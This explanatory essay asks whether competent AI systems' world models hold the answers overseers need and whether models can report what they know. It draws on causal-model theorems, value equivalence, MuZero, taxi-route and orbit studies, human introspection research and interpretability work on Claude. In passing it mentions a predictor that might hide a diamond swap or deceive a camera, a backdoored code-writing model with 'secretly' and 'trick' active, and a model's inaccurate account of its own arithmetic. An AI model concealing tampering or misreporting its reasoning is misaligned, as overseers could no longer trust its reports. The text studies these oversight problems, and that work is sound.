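A year earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent needs to know to keep performing well when its environment changes. Friedl and colleagues used the paper's result to show when honest answers are also true.

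Suppose a clinic's records show that flu and a high temperature go together. A system can use temperature to predict flu equally well whichever one it models as the cause. Then the clinic starts giving every patient a drug that lowers their temperature. If flu causes fever, just as many patients have flu as before, but their temperatures no longer show it. If fever caused flu, the drug would prevent some cases. To keep predicting well, the system must model the direction of causation correctly.

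Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that affects only its reward, a setup that Friedl and colleagues later adopted. Richens and Everitt represent the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and they intervene on it by, for example, fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or reversing it. In almost all such tasks, an observer can reconstruct every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the reward from the agent's best decisions across all such interventions. As in the bet on the latch, the observer mixes interventions in varying proportions and notes where the agent's decision changes.

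If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the reward fluctuates but never its average. The result does not cover variables that have no influence on the reward.

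The later theorem covers agents whose actions do affect the world, but the model it guarantees contains less. Richens and colleagues show this with two variables that change in the same step. Suppose that after some action the vault's alarm goes silent and its camera freezes. The transition probabilities show how often the two happen together, but not whether one caused the other. An agent could therefore pursue every goal in that vault as well as possible without any belief about whether the alarm's failure froze the camera. It would need one only if it had to keep working after, say, an electrician rewired the alarm.

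### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases.

Randomness weakens the inference because an agent could toss a coin on every bet. It would still have at least half the best possible chance of success, so a failure rate of 0.5 or more on these bets is compatible with complete ignorance. Below 0.5, Cifuentes can still recover the probabilities. With N attempts and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

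√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this is about 0.12 when P is 0.5, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. When P is 0.001, it is about 0.037, which is much larger than P itself, so the result is even less secure for rare events.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, a bet on 50 attempts covers all of the roughly one quadrillion possible sequences of results. Cifuentes replaces it with bets between just two sequences, such as the latch opening once or staying shut several times in a row. With the 30 percent latch, an optimal agent that does not randomise prefers three failures in a row (a 34 percent chance) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures (24 percent). Those two choices show that the latch's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The premise is more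 plausible for real systems if it requires competence only at goals this simple.

The extension to hidden states seems relevant to the argument about honesty, since overseers mostly want to know about things they cannot observe. But the theorem still recovers only the transition probabilities, which describe how the environment behaves in general, and not the state the environment is in now.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every state looks the same to the agent. It can still do as well as possible on the original bets by choosing the better option and then wandering at random, because it will eventually have turned the latch often enough. To choose well, it has to know how often the latch opens, but not whether it is standing at the latch or whether the latch has just opened. As Cifuentes notes, it can achieve a goal without being aware that it has done so. Such an agent might know exactly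 how often diamonds disappear from vaults without knowing whether a particular diamond is still there.

The result also relies on goals that refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. For instance, when every state looks the same, the agent's actions don't change what it observes. Developers can only reward what they can check, so training a real system may often be closer to the case where goals refer to observations. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if agents were penalized for being slow, because wandering at random would then no longer be the best strategy.

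### What it means for a policy to contain a model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says that researchers now use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues prove that a model exists in that last sense, because anyone who knows how the agent would choose in enough cases can calculate the transition probabilities from those choices. They say this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they cannot draw deeper conclusions about what it knows.

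An enormous table could list the right first action for every bet on the latch. An observer could work out from the table that the latch opens 30 percent of the time, even though that figure appears nowhere in it and looking up an action never uses it.

An overseer could try to get answers by offering the bets instead of asking questions. With 50 attempts there are 51 possible switching points, and the overseer could find the right one in about six bets by halving the range each time. But the overseer would have to describe the states precisely enough to build a goal out of them, which may be hard for a state like "the diamond is a fake". The agent would also have to pursue whatever goal it received.

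The bets are also designed to reveal how the world works, whereas an honest answer would include the agent's mistaken beliefs. In another version of their result, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot also be used to prove that competent agents have them.

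A person can memorise information that implies a fact without knowing the fact. A sailor who has memorised a harbour's tide tables, for example, can recite enough for an astronomer to work out the phases of the moon. But the sailor may never have heard that the moon affects the tides, and if asked when the next full moon was, he could honestly say he didn't know.

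## Questions that a competent agent's world model does not answer

AI systems' world models have gaps because no system has room for a model of everything. A model can still be accurate despite its gaps, as when a sailor knows his harbour's tides from tide tables but not the moon's role in them. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a logo, which doesn't affect whether a cup will spill but may be essential for identifying a chemical. A system that only had to prevent spills could do its job perfectly and be unable to answer questions about the logo.

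The second premise of the argument that honesty requires little extra from a competent system is that the system's world model contains the answers to the overseer's questions. If it doesn't, an honest system has no answers there to report.

### What a planner needs from its model

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards for what it does. Many such agents plan by estimating the *value* of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. They find these values with the *Bellman update*. The agent starts with a guess at the value of every state. It then replaces each guess with the reward it expects from its next action plus the guessed value of the state it expects to reach, reduced a little because it lies in the future. Repeating the update brings the guesses closer to the true values.

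For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a set of guesses *v*, the update is

T_π *v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, A) + γ *v*(S′) ].

Here A is the action that π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. E is the average over anything random.

A planner of this kind uses its model only to compute such updates. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) therefore call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The models may disagree about everything else. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to learn a model that is value equivalent to the real environment, rather than to predict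 everything that happens.

### A robot that knows nothing about counterfeits

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with ten positions. It carries one parcel at a time, either genuine or counterfeit, so there are 20 states. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the customer at position 10, whichever kind of parcel it carries, and γ is 0.9. At position 9 the customer is one move away, so the value is 1. At position 8 it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at position 1 it is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Each value is the same whether the parcel is genuine or counterfeit.

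A model with ten states, one for each position, therefore gives the same updates as the full 20-state model for any policy that ignores the parcel. The best policy ignores the parcel, so the robot plans equally well with either model. But the smaller model contains nothing about counterfeits. Even if every fake had a misspelled label in plain view of the robot's camera, the robot would have no reason to remember it. If the customer asks whether the parcel is genuine, the robot has no belief to report.

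A larger model could make the robot's answers worse. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that if part of the state never affects the value of any policy the model has to serve, the model can have that part change in any way without harming the agent's plans. With a 20-state model in which every counterfeit becomes genuine at position 5, the robot would still deliver every parcel by the shortest route. If the customer asked, it would honestly say the parcel was genuine, and it would sometimes be wrong.

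### How more goals narrow the choice of models

The robot can ignore whether a parcel is counterfeit only as long as nothing it does depends on that. Suppose the company sets up a returns desk at position 1 and rewards the robot for taking counterfeits there instead. At position 8, the value with a genuine parcel is still 0.9. With a counterfeit, the robot is seven moves away from the desk, so the value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A model that leaves out whether the parcel is genuine gives both cases the same value, so it must be wrong about at least one.

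Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. Requiring a model to give the right update for more policies or more functions of the state can rule out models but never adds new ones. If the model must give the right update for every policy and every function, only the true model is left. If the agent's network is too small to represent the true model, no model it can represent meets this requirement.

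They also give an upper limit on how many of the model's numbers remain free at each stage. If the robot can move left or right, a model of how its 20 states change has 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 free numbers. With *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions to serve, at most 20 × (40 − *mk*) of them remain free. For two policies ("always left" and "always right") and ten functions of position, the limit is 400. Ten more independent functions, which would have to involve the parcel, reduce it to zero.

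A single reward may never supply those extra functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al.) proves that a model that gives the right value for every policy is enough to find the best policy, even though the model may leave out many aspects of the environment. The delivery job requires even less, because the robot only has to compare policies that ignore the parcel. It could learn the value of every such policy, including one that paces back and forth forever, and each value would still depend only on position. The robot can therefore do its job perfectly, and know the exact value of every other way of moving through the corridor, without any information about counterfeits.

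This is compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models. Their agents must be competent at goals about any state of the environment, which would include reaching position 10 with a counterfeit. A robot that only makes deliveries is not general in this sense.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out how many goals are enough to recover a world model from an agent that learns the value of each action but has no explicit model. They ran the Bellman calculation backwards to find a model that would produce those values. If an action in a given state always has the same result, a single goal can be enough, provided it gives no two states the same score. If the results are partly random, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer often worked in practice. In FourRooms, a small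 grid of connected rooms, they recovered a nearly perfect model from one goal when nothing was random, four goals with wind, and 20 with teleportation. The delivery reward doesn't meet the single-goal condition, because a genuine parcel and a counterfeit score the same at every position.

Agents can also learn about things outside their goals. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move Reacher, a simulated arm, using four goals that concerned only the arm's position. The model they recovered was also accurate about the arm's speed, and a planner using it could bring the arm to speeds the agent had never trained for. This is probably because the arm's next position depends on its speed, so the agent needed both. In the corridor, by contrast, nothing connects the robot's position to what is in the parcel.

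An overseer can expect an agent's world model to cover whatever affects the agent's success, including many facts that are not part of any reward. Developers can extend the coverage by adding goals that depend on other facts, but this only works if somebody can tell whether the agent has met those goals. That may be the hard part when a goal depends on a latent variable, which the overseer cannot observe.

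### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero is a program from Google DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It plans by searching through possible moves with a learned model. The model predicts rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, but not what the board will look like. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues show that in a simplified version of MuZero's training, the lower the training error, the closer the model must be to value equivalence.

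In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the reward those actions brought. For the agent's usual behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over short stretches and less accurate over longer ones of up to ten steps (five in Breakout). They also tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and found that the error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

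A learned policy normally steers MuZero's search toward promising moves. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two environments. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among moves where the model is accurate.

Overseers often ask about moves an agent did not make. Someone investigating a crash in Lunar Lander would want to know what would have happened if the agent had fired its engine earlier. MuZero's model would give an answer, but that answer is less likely to be right if the agent rarely fires early. He et al. caution that their results may not hold for systems with additional training objectives, such as learning to predict what they will observe.

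### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A system that learns to predict its observations has to keep more information than the delivery robot does. If the robot had to predict its own camera images, it would need to remember the misspelled label. But such a system can still leave out whatever makes little difference to its predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns has room for 1,000 disks. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

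The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in a taxi route. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the models never saw the map. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. The first model found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

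The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

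They also collected 6,400 routes from the random-walk model and tried to draw a street map that fit them. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the true map.

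Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found an accurate map. From that activity, they could reliably identify the taxi's current intersection for 99.6 percent of intersections, and they could work out which intersection a move led to for 89 percent of legal moves. The model uses this map. When they edited its activity to place the taxi next to its destination, the model could complete the trip.

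Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to a different problem. The model sometimes loses track of where it is on the map, mostly when it has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Training routes began 9 moves from the destination, but the routes used to produce the impossible map had to cover a median of 32 moves. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, illegal turns became much less likely.

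The impossible map was therefore a poor guide to what this model knew. An overseer who judges a model by its mistakes may wrongly conclude that it lacks a fact. The models that learned from shortest paths may still have real gaps, since they broke down after far fewer detours and had seen much less varied routes. Even then, different training can help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), models that learned from shortest paths coped better with detours if they had practised predicting several turns at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead changed the test, using trips that required planning no further ahead than those in training, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

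### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets also learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). It found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was Newton's. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same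 method recovered the correct law.

Part of this failure may come from the data. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so positions alone give a network little information about the mass, which the force depends on. But three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues suspect that such networks learn only as much as they need for the next prediction. They found some support for this in the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. The taxi model does the same to a lesser degree. Beckmann and colleagues found that it stores intersections with the same exits in similar ways, so when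 it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the result for orbits depends on how researchers build the network. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. These changes improved its predictions but did not produce Newton's law.

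Limiting how far back the network could look finally worked. Liu and colleagues measured how well they could read the force, or the shape of the orbit, from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions along an orbit seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, much as Kepler did. A network given only two, which are too few to show the curve, calculates the force instead. The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, so a developer who chose between them on predictions alone would get the one with less precise information about force.

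Liu and colleagues simplified the original task by using a single time interval, and their orbits all involve one planet around a fixed sun. They also note that their method can only find quantities researchers already know to look for.

### Absent, derivable and mistaken answers

A fact is *absent* if the model contains nothing that bears on it, as with counterfeits in the robot's ten-state model. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving the most probable answer under the system's own model, so their definition does not cover this case, where the model gives no probabilities for counterfeits. Giving the robot even odds for every parcel would not help much, because "genuine" and "counterfeit" would then be equally probable and both would count as honest answers. The customer learns more if the robot says it has no information about whether the parcel is genuine.

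It takes few words to report that a model does not answer a question, but the reporter first has to recognise that it doesn't. A search that finds nothing is not enough, because the model may represent the fact in concepts unlike human ones. Methods for reading a model can also make it appear to contain an answer that it lacks. The procedure used by Letcher and colleagues starts with a guess at the agent's model and corrects it until it fits the agent's values. Where those values don't determine an answer, the initial guess remains. Suppose a researcher applied the procedure to a robot whose values settle everything about position, and started by treating all 20 states as equally likely after every move. The resulting model would give each parcel an even chance of being counterfeit, but that figure would come from the researcher's guess, not from the robot.

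The robot could also try to find out by inspecting the label, looking up the seller, or learning from examples of known fakes. Deliveries never required any of this, so the robot would be doing the extra work only to answer the question. It can be honest without doing that work, but an overseer who needs the answer will have to provide the resources for it.

A fact is *derivable* if it follows from what the model contains, even though nobody has worked it out yet. The robot's model has no entry for the number of moves between positions 2 and 9, but the robot can count them. A system's belief is whatever its world model implies, so the robot already has a belief about the number and only needs to calculate it. Some calculations are far longer. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has been able to work out the answer. Kepler published his first two laws in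 1609, and in 1687 Newton's *Principia* showed that Kepler's ellipses imply a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A system that knows only the ellipses can honestly say that it has not worked out the force.

A fact is *mistaken* if the model represents it wrongly. The robot whose counterfeits turn genuine at position 5 can answer at once, without new evidence or calculation. Its answer is sincere, and its perfect delivery record does not reveal the mistake, because no delivery depended on what was in the parcel. A model can also be wrong about things that affect the task. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) notes that a model can represent something the task requires and still mispredict how it will change.

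The robot might say "the parcel is genuine" because it has inspected the label, because its model is wrong, or because its reporter guessed where the model had no answer. The customer cannot tell which from the robot's statement alone. A test would need some parcels that the customer already knows to be fake.

In the vault, too, the predictor only has to track tampering that changes the camera's picture. If someone swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the swap leaves no trace in any later footage, the predictor can forecast that footage perfectly without recording which of the two is on the shelf. If the overseer then asked whether the diamond is still there, an honest predictor might have no answer to give.

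## Knowledge that a system uses but cannot report

Even if the vault's predictor tracks which stone is on the shelf, the part of the system that answers questions may be unable to use that information. The third premise of the argument that honesty takes little extra effort is that this part can use it. In a car, an engineer could make the premise true by connecting the dashboard voice to the route planner. This is harder to do for people and neural networks, because they can act on some of what they know without being able to put it into words.

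### Skills and faces

Many cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that such a cyclist still knows the muscle movements that keep him upright, since he performs them whenever he rides, even though he cannot say what they are. This is *tacit knowledge*, which shapes what people do but cannot be stated when they are asked.

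Polanyi explained this kind of knowledge by separating what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on details of the face without noticing them. If asked to describe the face, they usually give a description that fits millions of other people. The British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

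The cyclist cannot put his technique into words, but people can also be unable to report a fact about their surroundings. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones.

The vault's predictor could be in a similar position. It may use signs of tampering the way people use the shape of a chin, and forecast the camera images correctly without representing the tampering in a form it could report.

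Polanyi thought that some tacit knowledge could be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and people could easily see which syllables came before a shock once somebody had pointed them out. But the cyclist can ride without a motion study, so if an overseer needs one to get an answer, the study is part of the marginal cost of honesty.

### Wrong explanations for one's own choices

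People who don't know why they did something often give an explanation anyway. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, showed 52 shoppers four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

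In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as reasons for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

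When asked specifically, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed any influence. For each expected answer, the two researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the words had probably influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244 percent, so for some answers many more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one.

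Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. But they predicted these influences no better than the people reported them, so this choice may have biased the results less than one would expect.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings study, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes behind it. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and liked the last pair best, without knowing that its position made her like it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but an overseer may need to know the cause. If a system rejects loan applications because of the applicants' postcodes, the overseer needs to know that, even if the system can accurately describe everything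 else it considered.

A shopper who says she chose an item for its fabric may be sincere, but she would need the results of an experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's to give the correct explanation.

### Knowledge in a network's weights

A neural network's *weights* are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are temporary numbers it calculates from a particular input. Each part of the network receives activations from earlier parts, but never their weights. The network can therefore report information in its weights only if using those weights produces activations that express that information.

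Imagine a small network that scores flats, partly by how much daylight they get. The daylight reading *x* follows two paths. One multiplies it by 0.5 and then by 0.8, and the other multiplies it by 0.4 and then by 0.5. The network adds the results:

(0.5 × 0.8)*x* + (0.4 × 0.5)*x* = 0.6*x*.

Each unit of daylight is worth 0.6 points, but none of the four weights is 0.6. For a flat with a reading of 5, the two paths carry 2.5 and 2.0 after the first step, then 2.0 and 1.0 after the second, which add up to 3.0. The network applies the 0.6 figure to every flat, but none of these activations is 0.6, so a reporter that is given only the activations for one flat cannot read the figure from them.

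Somebody could find the figure by running the network again with a reading of 6 and seeing the total rise from 3.0 to 3.6. This is easy here because it takes only one more run and the input to change is obvious. In a language model with billions of weights, it may be hard to know which inputs to compare.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a clear mismatch between what a model does and what it reports in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from 30 million *features*, components that often respond to a recognisable concept. They could then trace which features influenced which others.

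To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at the same time. The first combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The second finds only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced the model's activity during this conversation and found the same two routes as before, so its explanation was wrong.

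They suggest that this happened because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights until they gave the right sums. Nothing in that process required the resulting method to match the explanations.

The last-digit rule also works where few people would notice any addition. To predict the publication year in one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the rule.

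The addition case shows that such mismatches happen, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from the successes. Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and manipulate those points to find the sum.

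Claude could report that the sum was 95 but not the method it used, which an overseer may not need to know. Sometimes it can also report a conclusion it reached along the way. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, were active in the model, and when the researchers suppressed them, its suggestion changed. When explaining its original suggestion, the model named preeclampsia.

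The difference may be that a diagnosis is a conclusion with a familiar name, which doctors often mention when they explain their questions. People rarely describe addition as an estimate combined with a rule for the last digit, so the model had few such explanations to imitate.

### Models that predict themselves

A model cannot look up its own weights, but it may be able to run them and observe the result. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about answers they had not yet given, such as what the second character of a model's answer to some prompt would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then reversed the roles.

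| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Both models had an advantage when predicting themselves, so a difference in capability does not fully explain the result. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without asking it any further questions about itself. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent.

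The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might work out internally what it would answer, then pick out the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

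The skill took 30,000 training examples to develop. Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers could find the correct answers by running the model, so the examples needed no human judgement. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, this also means that this kind of introspection has no practical use yet.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result in another area and also questions this kind of evidence. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. One model could then predict its own outputs better than the other can because those outputs are easier for it to learn, even without special access to its internal states.

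Another way to test introspection is to add a concept to a model's activations and see whether the model can report it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in a 2025 study and found, according to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), that models can sometimes tell that someone is altering their activations and can describe the added concept. Researchers still disagree about how much such reports reveal. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald whose title calls this kind of introspection "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model may notice a change without recognising what has changed. An added concept should be easier to report than a method for adding numbers, because the concept is already present as an activation.

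### Models that describe their own preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something closer to the 0.6 in the daylight example. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 to set how much each respect mattered. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

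The models learned to choose accordingly. The weights that the researchers estimated from the models' new choices had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the random weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. They also could not guess the weights from common sense, since a random weight was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

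| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

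A correlation of 0.54 means that the models' reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, which rises to about 55 percent after practice. Even then, the models were often wrong, as people are. Plunkett and colleagues note that 0.80 is the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and those that guide their choices.

These results weaken the case that networks cannot report what is in their weights. The models learned their preferences only from examples of choices, as a person might learn a skill, but they could still describe those preferences fairly well. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models did this by introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices might, as a side effect, have taught a model to describe Macbeth's taste. The explanation may not matter to an overseer who only wants correct reports, unless the reports become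 less accurate on subjects where nobody can check them.

Practice in reporting the weights was easy to provide because the researchers already knew the correct values. For preferences they had not chosen, they could estimate the weights from 100 of the model's decisions. Developers cannot use this method to get the right answers for a latent variable that has no clear effect on a model's choices.

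### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a general account of which internal states a language model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a model's activations affects what it will say. If *h*_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and word position *t*, the lens uses

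J_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t ].

The fraction is the effect of a small change at position *t* on the model's final layer at position *t*′, which is either the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 texts. The researchers multiply a set of activations by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say. They use an average because an activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons that don't apply in others.

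Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and a hidden instruction in search results.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes word-like patterns in a model's activity. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares the patterns to the *global workspace* in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available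 to many processes at once. It compares the rest of the model's activity to the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing.

If this account is right, the third premise holds for part of what a model knows. A model can probably also put into words the information it needs for several steps of reasoning, because it uses the same patterns to reason and to report. The researchers tested this link by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the new patterns removed most of the improvement. For the vault, this suggests that the predictor could more easily report a plan to deceive the camera if it had to reason about the plan step by step than if it recognised the trick automatically.

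The lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. A model may therefore be able to report something the lens misses. It may also fail to mention something it could report. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising its paper, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary therefore offers an outside view but is not a separate test of the results.

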